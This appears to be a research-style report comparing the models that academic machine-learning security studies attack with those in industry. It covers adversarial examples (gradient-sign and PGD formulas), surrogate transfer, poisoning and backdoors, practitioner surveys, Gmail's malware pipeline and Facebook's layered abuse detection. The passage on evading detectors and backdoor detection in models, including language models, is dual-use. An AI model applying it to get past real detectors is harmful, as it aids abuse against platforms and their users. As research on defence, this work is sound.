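# The gap between academic and industrial model architectures in machine-learning security research

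## Models, systems and the difference between them

Machine-learning security research studies deliberate attempts to make machine-learning models fail. Its applied branch covers models that learn from past examples to detect harmful things: malware (software that damages a device or spies on its owner), phishing pages that imitate real websites to collect passwords, spam, network intrusions, and abuse on social platforms. Companies run such detectors every day. Academic researchers test how easily an attacker can fool a detector, but usually on models they built themselves, because they cannot access the companies' models. The gap between academic and industrial architectures is the difference between the models in those studies and those in commercial use. It matters because a weakness or defence found in the laboratory may not exist in the commercial product.

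Spam detection on a social network shows the difference. *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes the detector that most papers on the subject assume, which is a single classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). It labels a post "block" or "allow" based on its content, and the person who wrote the post sees the verdict. A spammer can therefore keep changing words and checking the verdict until the post gets through.

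Facebook's detector, which one co-author knew from working at Meta, has several layers in sequence, with the content classifier last. A spammer whose post disappears does not learn which layer caught it. The system may ban the user, remove the post, require a test to prove that the user is human, or do nothing for a while, and its response to the same post may vary. So a spammer learns very little by changing one word at a time.

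### The model and the chain around it

A learning algorithm produces a machine-learning model from training data. The model's architecture is its design, including its type, its layers or trees, and the form of input it takes. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple calculations, and its input can be the pixels of an image or the bytes of a file. Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They are common on tabular data, where each input is a row of measured properties, such as the size of a file or the age of a web domain. In this report, a self-designed model is one that researchers build and train for their own study.

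A deployed system is the whole chain of preprocessing, one or more models, rules, human review and response. Some inputs never reach a model. For example, a network intrusion detector may handle traffic that matches a known attack without using machine learning.

Gmail's defence against malware is a well-documented chain of this sort. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) explains that Gmail first compares an attachment with the signatures of known malware. If nothing matches, a neural network called Magika, working alongside older tools, identifies the file's type and routes it to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDF documents. Running the most advanced scanners on every file would be too slow and expensive. Detection therefore depends on correct routing, because a file sent to the wrong scanner may never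 reach the one that would have recognised it.

### Attacks, and what the attacker knows

Evasion means getting a malicious input past a detector. An adversarial example is something narrower, an input altered so that a model misclassifies it. Write M for the model, x for an input with true label y, and δ for the alteration. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if three things hold:

- M(x) = y, so the model was right about the original;
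- the true label of x + δ is still y;
- M(x + δ) ≠ y, so the model is wrong about the altered version.

The condition on the true label rules out changes such as repainting a picture of a cat until it really shows a dog. Papers on images usually also require δ to be too small for a person to notice. Nasr and colleagues point out that this requirement makes little sense for malware, which is not judged by eye. A file's true label depends on whether it does harm when it runs.

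An adversarial example can fool a model and still fail to evade the system if another component blocks it. An attack can also succeed against the system without the model making a mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on image scaling, the preprocessing step that shrinks a picture before an object recogniser reads it. The shrinking turned the attacker's picture into a picture of something else, which the model then labelled correctly.

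Robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct answers when an attacker alters its inputs. Researchers often measure it by the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong, so a lower rate means higher robustness.

To find a good δ for a neural network, attackers in research papers typically use the gradient, the direction in which small changes to an input most increase the model's error. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, give the formula for one of the simplest methods, the fast gradient sign method:

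x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x* is the altered input, J measures the model's error, θ is the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), ∇ₓ J is the gradient with respect to the input, and ε is the step size. For an image, the method calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the error, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger method, repeats the step several times while keeping the total change within a limit.

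Attackers usually don't have the target model's parameters θ, because companies rarely release them. Without them, an attacker can send the target many inputs and use the outputs to adjust later inputs. The attacker can also train a surrogate model to stand in for the target, compute adversarial examples on it, and send them to the target, hoping they work there too.

Which of these options is realistic depends on the threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and strategy. The spammer might want to show users an advertisement, know that some detector exists, control a handful of accounts, and plan to blur the image. Much of the literature describes an attacker's knowledge as "white-box", "gray-box" or "black-box", but Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers use these terms to mean quite different things. For example, a "white-box" attacker has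 the training data in some papers but not in others. They recommend describing knowledge of each component separately as perfect, limited or zero. An attacker who has an exact copy of the model but knows nothing about the preprocessing has only limited knowledge of the system.

### Open, closed and invisible systems

How much an outsider can learn about a system also depends on how its owner releases it. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system open if its source code is public. Their examples include the driver-assistance program OpenPilot and the language model GPT-2. A researcher can read an open system's code, run it, and trace a failure to the component that caused it.

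A closed system accepts inputs and returns outputs, but its users cannot inspect the code or components. Google Translate, which is free to use, and Clarifai, an image-recognition service that restricts use, are both closed. An outside researcher can learn that an attack works without learning why. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack in which certain character changes made Google Translate produce wrong translations. Nobody outside Google could determine whether the model or a preprocessing bug was at fault.

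With an invisible system, even the output is hard to observe. Examples include Facebook's spam detection and software that manages a company's network, where employees notice only that the connection has become slower. The people affected may not know whether anything happened, when, or why.

These labels depend on the person as well as the system, since every system is open to its own developers. They can also differ for parts of the same chain. For example, Google has published Magika, one part of Gmail's chain, with its parameters, but the sender of an attachment cannot see the rest of the chain.

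Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which gives some idea of how common each kind of access is. Of the respondents, 32.8 per cent said that third parties could send inputs to their model and see the outputs, 7.4 per cent said that third parties could send inputs but not see the outputs, and 25.1 per cent said that third parties had no access. Only 4.1 per cent said that third parties could both access the model itself and submit inputs to it, which a perfect-knowledge evasion attack requires.

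The limits on queries were also far from what papers assume. About 16 per cent of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries and about as many set no limit, while 4.8 per cent allowed between 100 and 1,000. Eight of the eleven query-based attack papers in the comparison needed a number in that middle range. I would not read these percentages too precisely for security products in particular, since

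 only 13.7 per cent of the respondents' companies worked in cybersecurity, and a quarter of the respondents left at least one of the access questions blank.

### Architecture, training data, surrounding system

A laboratory model can differ from a commercial one in its architecture, its training data, and the system around it. Studies often fail to separate these differences. When Alecci and colleagues tried to test the models of large technology companies through their public interfaces, they needed a surrogate model but did not know what data the companies had trained on, in what proportions, or with which architecture.

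They then ran an experiment to separate these factors. For three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they collected pictures from two search engines, set four class ratios, and trained three well-known image networks on each combination, producing 72 models. They used each model in turn as the surrogate for seven attacks on all the models for the same task. The attacks worked best when surrogate and target shared an architecture, even if their data came from different sources, and almost failed when the architectures differed. Mismatched data and class ratios also made the attacks less effective. The networks were old and the tasks easy, so the sizes of these effects may not hold elsewhere, but the experiment shows that researchers can measure the effect of each factor separately.

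*Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) points to a contradiction in the usual threat model, in which the attacker knows nothing about the target model yet trains the surrogate on exactly the same data. Such experiments change the architecture but not the data, so their success rates probably overstate how well an attack would work for someone who has neither. Evaluations of defences have a similar problem. Researchers had mostly tested adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, on a narrow and homogeneous set of models, so *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) extended an earlier experiment to cover it.

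The surrounding system is harder to isolate because outsiders seldom have one to take apart. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) isolates it on a small scale. Its surrogate and target share the later components of an image-recognition pipeline and differ in only one part, either the purifier that cleans an image before classification or the encoder that turns it into numbers. Attacks transferred weakly when the differing parts did not share robust behaviour, so sharing the rest of the pipeline was not enough to make an attack work.

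### Three meanings of "transfer"

"Transfer" also has several meanings. Most often it means that an attack input made on one model also works on another. It can also mean that a ranking of defences holds on another model, so that the best defence in the laboratory is also the best in the product, or that a measured robustness figure holds, so that a 20 per cent attack success rate in the laboratory is about 20 per cent in the product. An attacker needs only the attack to transfer. A company choosing between defences needs the ranking to hold, and a company estimating its own risk needs the figure to hold.

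To illustrate the difference between models and systems, suppose a researcher uses an undefended laboratory model to make 1,000 attack inputs. The researcher then tries them on a laboratory model and a company's model, each with no defence, with defence A and with defence B. The table gives invented attack success rates.

| | Laboratory model | Company's model |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95% | 80% |
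| Defence A | 20% | 60% |
| Defence B | 40% | 35% |

The attack transfers to the company's undefended model, which four in five inputs fool. But the ranking of the defences doesn't transfer, because A is better than B in the laboratory and worse at the company. A's laboratory figure of 20 per cent is also wrong by a factor of three. If the company's model had scored 50 per cent with A and 70 per cent with B, the ranking would have held, but the laboratory figures would still have been useless for estimating risk.

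The ranking of defences can also change with the architecture used to compute the attack. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five detectors of manipulated face images and attacked each with inputs computed on the same architecture and on the other four. PGD transferred well, succeeding 99.6 per cent of the time on the same architecture and 89.8 per cent across architectures. Averaged over three attacks, the best defence against inputs from the same architecture held the success rate to 1.1 per cent. Against inputs from other architectures, it held the rate to only 20.1 per cent, while two defences whose training included adversarial examples from several architectures held it to 14.4 and 6.2 per cent.

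On pictures from another dataset, the defence with the 1.1 per cent rate did worse than no defence, with an attack success rate of 59.1 per cent compared with 53 per cent. This comparison needs some care because Serrano and colleagues changed the test pictures but kept the detectors' training data the same. Their success rate also counts every attacked picture that a detector gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without the attack.

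A model's robustness is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is as a surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made with adversarially trained models transferred significantly better than those made with ordinary models. Even the same model may be robust in one test and not in another. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), the image network ResNet20 had a perfect score against every attack in one set of physical tests, but no model in the study was completely robust when the attack inputs came from other models.

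## Which models published studies attack and defend

Researchers rarely test the models that companies run, which makes poor transfer between architectures matter more to defenders. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed three years of papers on attacks against machine learning and defences against them at four leading security conferences. More than 80 per cent of the papers tested only models or systems that the researchers had developed themselves.

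### Eighty-eight papers from 2019 to 2021

The conferences were CCS, NDSS, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which together published 1,549 papers in those years. Apruzzese and colleagues found 131 candidates by taking the papers from sessions on machine learning and scanning the titles and abstracts of the rest. They dropped papers on federated learning (training one model across many separate devices), papers on secure or efficient computation, and general analyses that proposed no attack or defence, which left 88. Two authors read each paper separately, answered 12 questions about it, and then discussed their answers.

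Almost three quarters of the papers were mainly about attacks, and about half dealt with evasion. Researchers tested only neural networks in 89 per cent of the papers. Ten papers tested other models, such as decision trees, and two of those included no neural network. 63 per cent of the papers used image data, and about 80 per cent relied on benchmarks, the public datasets that researchers share to compare results.

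The neural-network figure matters because attacks and defences that rely on a neural network's gradient may not work on decision trees, which have no such gradient. (Gradient-boosted trees are named for their training method.)

Few of the papers dealt with the kind of detector that security companies sell. Apruzzese and colleagues put the share on malware, phishing or intrusion detection at 5 per cent, but their own table of the 88 papers points to a higher share. It lists five papers with malware data, two with phishing pages and five with network traffic, which together make up about 14 per cent. At least one of the network papers is about identifying the websites that people visit, not about intrusions, but malware and phishing alone come to 8 per cent.

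The 89 per cent figure is high partly because most of the field worked on images, where neural networks are the obvious choice. All five malware papers in the table tested at least one model that wasn't a neural network.

About 20 per cent of the papers tested a real system. The table lists 16 of these papers, of which nine tested closed systems, six tested open ones, and one tested both. None tested an invisible system like Facebook's spam detection, probably because companies protect such systems with confidentiality agreements. The table lists no real system for any of the 12 papers on malware, phishing and network traffic. The category of real systems is fairly generous, since it includes very popular public models such as the object detector YOLO. At least one paper counted under commercial services had the service train a custom model and then attacked that model.

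Nearly 80 per cent of the papers tested a single model without any of the components that would surround it in use, and this share hardly changed over the three years. (The main text gives 20 per cent in one place, but the appendix that explains the coding gives nearly 80.) *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) links this to the defences that researchers propose, because a threat model that contains only a model naturally leads them to change the model, by filtering its inputs or retraining it. It also argues that some of the access attackers need in these studies would, in a real company, be a sign of a much bigger security problem than adversarial examples.

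Apruzzese and colleagues do not blame individual researchers, writing that "taken individually, all of these papers are correct." Someone who wants to know why neural networks misclassify altered pictures can reasonably build one and test it. But when most of a field makes the same choice, nobody learns much about the other models. The share of papers on images did fall, from over 75 per cent in 2019 to about 50 per cent in 2021, as more researchers turned to audio, graphs and games.

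### How weak targets distort results

Two models with the same architecture can behave differently if one was trained better. In *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 910 public image classifiers to see whether attacks work as well on them as on researchers' own models. Papers on security, privacy and related subjects supplied 245 of the classifiers. The other 665, which they call benchmark models, came from software libraries, competitions and papers on other topics. Most makers of the benchmark models had aimed for the highest possible accuracy.

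Most of the security models used simple, popular architectures such as ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Most were also trained on small images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which show animals and objects in 10 and 100 classes, or SVHN, which shows house numbers. Only a few papers used ImageNet-1k, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The whole collection covers 220 architectures and 42 datasets.

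Zhang and colleagues found that security models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were also less accurate than benchmark models, even those with similar architectures. They found the same problem in well-known papers on stealing models and on extracting private information from them. The CIFAR-100 models in those papers averaged 69.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.5 per cent for the benchmark models.

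Zhang and colleagues think the security models are less accurate because security researchers do limited tuning, often picking one set of training settings and spending their effort on the attack. This is plausible, but some of the models may also be less accurate by design. Most of the downloadable security models came from research on adversarial examples, and adversarial training often makes a model less accurate on unaltered pictures. Overfitting, the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data, was similar in the two groups for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k, but the security models overfitted less on CIFAR-100.

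Attacking a weak target model can reverse a study's finding. In model stealing, an attacker sends inputs to a target, records the outputs, and trains a surrogate to imitate them. Zhang and colleagues did this to 389 benchmark models, using half of each target's training images as the inputs. The more accurate the target was, the less accurate its surrogate tended to be. The correlation was −0.69 on CIFAR-10 and −0.87 on CIFAR-100, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. On ImageNet-1k, the targets averaged 73.1 per cent accuracy and the surrogates 36.3 per cent.

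Among the least accurate CIFAR-10 security models, the correlation was +0.998, probably because many of them were easy to copy almost exactly, so the copy's accuracy followed the target's. A researcher who tested only models like these would conclude that better models are easier to steal, but the opposite was true of the benchmark models.

The copies' low scores also call for some caution, because Zhang and colleagues trained their standard surrogate, a ResNet-18, with one short recipe of 30 passes through the data. An attacker who spent more time on training might do better. A larger surrogate, which earlier research had recommended, produced worse copies on all three datasets where they tried it.

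In membership inference, the attacker tries to tell whether a particular picture was in the training data. Attacks are usually scored from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Against the CIFAR-10 and SVHN benchmark models, the better of the two main attacks averaged about 0.565. Earlier papers had reported much higher scores on the same datasets, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the self-designed models in those papers were less accurate and overfitted more.

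Weak training can also hide a risk. At a similar level of overfitting, the least accurate security models appeared less vulnerable to membership inference than the benchmark models. Researchers therefore can't correct for a weak target by assuming that real models are always safer or always less safe.

Defences have the same problem. A backdoor is a hidden pattern that an attacker plants during training, so that any input containing it gets the output the attacker wants. Neural Cleanse, a well-known tool for finding backdoors, flagged 20.9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 benchmark models and 13.7 per cent of the SVHN ones. Zhang and colleagues assumed that these models were clean, and after examining the flagged patterns, they judged them all to be false alarms. The rate was far higher than in the original Neural Cleanse paper. Two other detectors, STRIP and NEO, raised no false alarms.

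The benchmark models are still not industrial models, although companies have built some public models into their products. The main experiments also leave out evasion because other benchmarks already covered it. The experiments show how much training quality can change a result, but not how much a particular company's model differs from the laboratory models.

### Targets in language research

Researchers who work on text usually have less need to train a model from scratch, because they can download one. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. The review searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". It is mainly about research ethics, but it also records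 which models each paper attacked or defended.

Some papers used simple models that the researchers had trained themselves, such as Bi-LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads a sentence in both directions. Others used BERT and RoBERTa, language models that Google and Meta released for anyone to download. Still others used GPT models. Lent and colleagues put all the GPT models under one label, from GPT-2, which is open, to GPT-3.5, which was available only through OpenAI's service, so readers can't tell from the label how many papers tested a closed commercial model. The chart of targets also leaves out models that appeared in only one or two papers.

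An old architecture isn't necessarily confined to academic research. BERT and RoBERTa were no longer the most capable language models by the time of the review, but Lent and colleagues note that they were still in wide circulation. A company that sorts messages with a BERT model may learn more from a paper on BERT than from one on the newest chatbot.

The papers varied much less in the language of their data than in their choice of models. English appeared in 97 per cent of them, even though recent work suggests that multilingual models may be easier to attack than English-only ones.

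Lent and colleagues describe one team that avoided deployed systems in its work on adversarial attacks so that it would not harm users. Researchers may therefore use a self-designed or downloaded model as a precaution or because they have no access to anything better.

### Papers from 2023 onwards

Later reviews cover narrower subjects than the survey of 88 papers, so their percentages can't be combined with its figures to show a trend, but they do show that some of the same habits have lasted. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 183 papers on defences against backdoors, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. About three quarters of the papers in their year-by-year table date from 2023 or later.

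More than 73 per cent of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. Only about 20 per cent of the papers used ImageNet-1k. Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own with 16 defences, three datasets and four architectures. The defences' effectiveness varied greatly between set-ups, and results on the easy datasets did not carry over to the harder ones. So a company that picks a defence because it did well on MNIST has little reason to expect the same on its own data.

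Large language models are expensive to train, so security researchers use existing ones, often a small open model in place of a large commercial one. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) lists common mistakes in 72 papers on the security of these models. One mistake is that researchers extended their findings to models they had not tested, without enough evidence. The reviewers judged this problem clearly present in 15 of the papers and partly present in another 19.

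Of the 72 papers, 53 described the model too vaguely to identify it exactly, for example by omitting the version. This is especially serious for commercial models, which can change while keeping the same name. A reader may not know whether the company still runs the model that a paper tested.

Models for tabular data get less attention. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) systematically reviews 53 papers from computer security, finance and other fields on attacks against these models. Abad and colleagues covered more than three times as many papers on backdoor defences alone, though the comparison is rough because the two reviews chose their papers differently.

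The pattern seems to have partly changed. Researchers now test a wider range of data than in 2019, and language researchers often work with models also used outside universities. But small image datasets still dominate research on backdoor defences, and researchers still draw conclusions about models they haven't tested.

### What practitioners say about access and data

The industrial side of the comparison comes from a practitioner survey that Grosse and colleagues ran between April and July 2023. They found respondents through personal contacts, social media and professional Slack groups. Just over half had models in production, and most worked for companies based in Europe or North America. They estimate a margin of error of about 6 per cent, but this calculation suits a random sample better than one of volunteers, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

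The respondents' answers were compared with six kinds of attack from the literature. Each attack was possible against at least some of the respondents' systems, but several of the threat models assumed the attacker had more access than most companies allow.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data to make the model worse. An earlier review of 16 poisoning papers found that 13 assumed the attacker could alter between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Yet 71.6 per cent of respondents said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and only 6.6 per cent said it was public. A backdoor attack usually also requires the attacker to send the finished model an input with the hidden pattern, but only 4.7 per cent of respondents allowed outsiders access to both the training data and the inputs.

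An attacker may act earlier, by altering public data before the company collects it. Of the respondents, 30.3 per cent used no public data for training and 20.4 per cent got less than a tenth of their training data from public sources, while some relied on public data heavily. Grosse and colleagues estimate that an attack which needs to alter 5 per cent of the data could affect 40.6 per cent of respondents' models. This figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because they didn't know what checks companies run on public data or how much of it one attacker could change.

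Attackers can also use ready-made models to attack a company without touching its data. Of the respondents, 48.1 per cent took a model from someone else and trained it further on their own data. In the earlier review, 12 of the 32 backdoor papers studied this situation, so the literature here is reasonably close to practice.

Query limits are one case where a mismatch is easy to overstate. The table compares the number of queries that published attacks need with the number that respondents allowed. Of the respondents, 19.1 per cent gave no answer.

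| Queries | Query-based evasion papers | Model-stealing papers | Respondents who allow this many |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | – | 15.6% |

Few respondents fall in the row with most of the evasion papers, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the company allows 100,000 or sets no limit. The last three rows together contain 24.1 per cent of respondents, so roughly a quarter of these systems would allow enough queries for most of the published evasion attacks. At least half would not, since they allow no queries or fewer than 100. The assumption that attackers can make enough queries is therefore too generous as a general rule, but it is realistic for some systems.

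Grosse and colleagues tested whether company size, knowledge of AI security and other factors were related to outsiders' access to the model, its outputs or its training data, and found no statistically significant relationship. They suggest that the business model or the type of application may matter more. Researchers therefore can't assume that a large company, or one with security experts, restricts access.

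More surprisingly, 27.2 per cent of respondents worked with data that had 10 to 100 features, and 25.8 per cent with 100 to 1,000. A feature is one of a model's input values, such as a file's size or the brightness of one pixel. An MNIST picture has 784 features and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072, while an ImageNet-1k photograph typically has about 150,000 by the time a model reads it. Datasets as large as ImageNet-1k were not common in the sample.

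This weakens the usual complaint about "toy" datasets, at least as far as size goes. Moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1k would take researchers further from many companies' data. According to Grosse and colleagues, the literature lacks work on data with few features and very many examples. In their survey, the combination of 10 to 100 features and 100,000 to 100 million training examples tied for most common, and they could not name an academic dataset that matched it.

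Data with few features also gives an attacker fewer places to hide a change. An attacker can spread a tiny change over thousands of pixels in an image, but a table might have only 30 columns, some of which may be impossible to alter. The attacker may also need to know the subject well to tell which changes are realistic. Of the respondents, 37.8 per cent worked with an expert in the subject of their data, which suggests that this knowledge matters in building the models too.

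Speed is another practical limit. More than a third of respondents needed real-time responses from their systems, and only 11 per cent said time didn't matter at all. Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences almost never report running time or memory use. A company may therefore be unable to tell from such a paper whether the defence would meet its time and memory limits, even if the paper tested the same architecture the company uses.

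### What paper counts leave out

Nearly all of these counts describe only academic work. Companies rarely publish the architectures of their security models, so there is no comparable set of 88 commercial detectors to compare with the 88 papers. The figure of 89 per cent for neural networks can't show how unrepresentative the papers are, because nobody outside the companies knows the equivalent figure for industry. Among industrial systems, Gmail's file-type classifier is a neural network, while Facebook's system also uses other types of model. The survey by Grosse and colleagues provides some evidence on access and data, but it doesn't report which architectures the respondents used.

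Counting also gives every difference equal weight. Results on ResNet-18 might apply closely to a company's own image model or hardly at all, depending on how the company trained the model and on the system around it. Finding out requires tests on the company's system, and only 10 of the 88 papers included a closed system.

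## Facebook's layered abuse detection

None of the 88 papers tested an invisible system like Facebook's, so most public knowledge of its abuse detection comes from the people who run it. Three papers with authors from the company describe the order of the layers, one of the account detectors, and how the system chooses a response. David Freeman, who worked there, co-wrote all three, so they aren't independent sources.

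### The four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues describe a funnel with four layers: automation, access, activity and application. A spammer has to get past all of them.

The automation layer checks whether a script or bot is behind an action. It covers both reading and posting, including by visitors who have not logged in. It also hinders query-based attacks that send many inputs in a short time.

Anyone who wants to post needs an account or some other permission, and the access layer checks whether they obtained it legitimately. Most malicious activity comes from fake or hijacked accounts, but attackers also use fake advertiser accounts and stolen access tokens (digital keys that let software act for a user).

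The activity layer examines behaviour, such as how an account interacts with other users, which actions it takes and how fast. Very few people buy counterfeit sunglasses because of a spam post, so a spammer has to reach many people quickly to make money, which ordinary users don't do. A patient spammer who posts rarely and imitates a normal user is harder to catch. Apruzzese and colleagues find it acceptable for this layer to miss such spammers, because imitating a normal user takes a lot of effort and a single post earns very little.

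The application layer examines the content itself. It includes the deep-learning classifiers that research papers typically attack, such as detectors of nudity or hate speech. Ordinary users also post forbidden material, and the first three layers may have no reason to stop them. If those layers work well, most violations that reach the content classifiers are small in scale and come from real people. Laboratory tests that use mass-produced spam therefore give the classifiers inputs they should rarely receive at Facebook.

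Each layer can contain neural networks, simpler models and hand-written rules, and the layers share results. For example, a fake-account detector in the access layer may flag an account as suspicious, but with too little confidence to block it. The activity layer can then lower the limit on how fast that account may act, a change the spammer may not notice.

### What a blocked sender sees

When any detection layer judges something malicious, a separate response layer decides what to do about it, so the response doesn't reveal which layer made the judgment. A spammer whose post disappears may spend days altering the picture when the system had flagged the account.

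Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since published a detailed design for this step. Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Response Optimization*, argue that the goal of an abuse-fighting system is to choose good responses, and that a better yes-or-no classifier is only a means to that. Their example has three possible responses to an account: do nothing, show a CAPTCHA (a test meant to stop programs but not people), or disable the account. For each response, the system predicts the effect on abuse and on legitimate use, and looks for the lowest value of

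abuse + w · cost

Here abuse is the change in the number of spam posts compared with doing nothing, cost is the number of legitimate posts lost, and w is the number of spam posts the company would accept to avoid losing one legitimate post.

Suppose a hijacked account sends spam while its owner keeps posting normally. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a CAPTCHA would prevent eight spam posts and lose one legitimate post, while disabling the account would prevent ten and lose three. The system chooses the response with the lowest score, calculated as the weight w times the legitimate posts lost, minus the spam posts prevented. If w is 5, the CAPTCHA scores 5 − 8 = −3 and disabling scores 15 − 10 = 5, so the system shows a CAPTCHA. If w is 0.5, the scores are −7.5 and −8.5, so the system disables the same account. A controller adjusts the weights using the previous day's data to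 stay within the company's budgets.

The system also deliberately adds randomness by drawing each prediction from a range of plausible values, so it sometimes tries a response that looks second best in order to learn from the result. Its inputs include classifier scores, the account's age, earlier responses to it, and the number of accounts using the same internet address. An attacker who lowers one classifier's score may therefore see no difference, or one unrelated to the score.

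Wilson and colleagues tested the system on scraping, the automated copying of users' information. It reduced the volume of abuse by 59 per cent on Instagram and 4.5 per cent on Facebook compared with hand-written rules applied to classifier outputs, with no negative effect on their measures of ordinary use. They attribute the difference to how mature the old and new systems were on each network, so neither figure is much of a guide to what another company could expect. When attackers began to get around one of the responses, the system started using that response less often without anyone rewriting a rule. An attack that works in one week's test may therefore fail the next week, even if the classifiers have not changed.

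### A detector that reads the social graph

Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration, according to the conference slides for a detector called Deep Entity Classification (DEC). *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture of this detector, which handles the harder cases that remain, after more than two years of use. DEC classifies accounts, so its job is closest to that of the access layer, although the paper is older than the four-layer description.

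The most unusual part of DEC is its input. A direct feature describes the account itself, such as its age or the number of friend requests it has sent. A deep feature summarises the things connected to the account, such as the average age of its friends' accounts or the number of friend requests those friends have sent. ("Deep" refers to steps through the network of connections, not to deep learning.) DEC follows links to users, groups, photos, devices and internet addresses, usually two steps out, and calculates averages, percentiles and other statistics. This produces more than 20,000 features per account. To limit computation, DEC samples up to 50 neighbours for a feature and takes a different sample each time.

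DEC leaves out direct features. In one experiment, a spam model relied so heavily on whether a user had posted a link that it flagged almost everyone who posted links. A spammer could also have avoided that feature by putting the web address inside a picture, which is much easier than changing the behaviour of all their friends and their friends' friends.

Training has two stages because reliable labels are scarce:

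1. A neural network learns from about 32 million accounts with approximate labels for four kinds of abuse (fake, compromised, spam and scam) and 260 million accounts presumed benign. The abuse labels come from user reports, existing rules and known waves of attacks. Manual checks of a sample found the approximate labels to be 90 to 95 per cent precise.
2. The network's last hidden layer turns the 20,000 features into 32 numbers. Gradient-boosted trees take these numbers as input and learn from 240,000 accounts that human reviewers have labelled, half of them abusive.

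Xu and colleagues compared this design with two others on 60,000 accounts that had passed early checks, such as those at registration and login. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive accounts that the model flags. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random abusive account higher than a random benign one.

| Model | Input | AUC | Recall at 95% precision |
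|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient-boosted trees | About 100 direct features | 0.81 | Never reached 95% precision |
| Neural network, one stage | Deep features | 0.89 | 22% |
| DEC, two stages | Deep features | 0.90 | 50% |

The new input accounts for most of the improvement in AUC. The second stage barely changes AUC but more than doubles recall at high precision. That matters because Facebook needs high precision to avoid punishing large numbers of innocent users.

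The 50 per cent figure may not hold in actual use, because half the test accounts were abusive and the real share is far lower. If Xu and colleagues calculated precision directly on that balanced set, DEC wrongly flagged about 2.6 per cent of benign accounts. At that rate, on a network where 5 per cent of accounts are abusive, about half of all flagged accounts would be innocent. Precision in actual use never fell below 97 per cent over a month of checks, so the live system presumably used a stricter threshold and caught a smaller share of abusive accounts.

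The live results fit this. Reviewers found that 3.8 per cent of accounts on Facebook were abusive, and Xu and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 5.2 per cent without DEC. By that estimate, DEC's recall on the abusive accounts that every other system had missed was 27 per cent. Even Facebook's own offline test gave a much higher recall than live use, although the two groups of accounts were not identical.

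The evidence that attackers can't adapt to DEC is weaker. Xu and colleagues write that attackers had sometimes adapted to new detectors within hours, and that Facebook had no such reports after DEC's launch. DEC's recall also seemed stable over the month. Xu and colleagues discuss how an attacker might control the deep features by building a large group of connected fake accounts, and give reasons why this should fail, but they don't report trying it.

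### What an outsider would be missing

DEC's models are small by current standards, and a researcher could copy them quite easily. The paper gives the size of each layer in the neural network (512, 64 and 32 units), the number and depth of the trees (seven, at most four levels deep), and the main training settings.

Outside researchers would have difficulty reproducing DEC because they lack Facebook's data. The paper gives only examples of the features, and calculating them requires private information about friends, devices and IP addresses. More than half of the approximate abuse labels come from Facebook's internal rules, and the human reviewers see hundreds of signals for each account. An outsider who collected public profiles would get mainly direct features, which DEC leaves out.

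The outsider would also need the right accounts to test. DEC's hardest cases are those that Facebook's other defences have let through, and nobody can reproduce that selection without the other defences. Computing power is a further problem, since DEC used 0.7 per cent of Facebook's global processor capacity. (It saved more than that by removing abusive accounts.)

DEC is also only one of several detectors. *TIES* (2020) presents another Facebook model, a neural network that analyzes how users interact over time. Its uses include finding fake accounts and limiting misinformation. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a researcher can safely assume a social network uses machine learning against spam, but could hardly build a realistic equivalent of that system without knowing its architecture.

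### How much four layers can change a result

Suppose that each of four layers lets through 30 per cent of attempts, and that passing one layer makes an attempt no more or less likely to pass another. The share that passes all four is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or 0.81 per cent.

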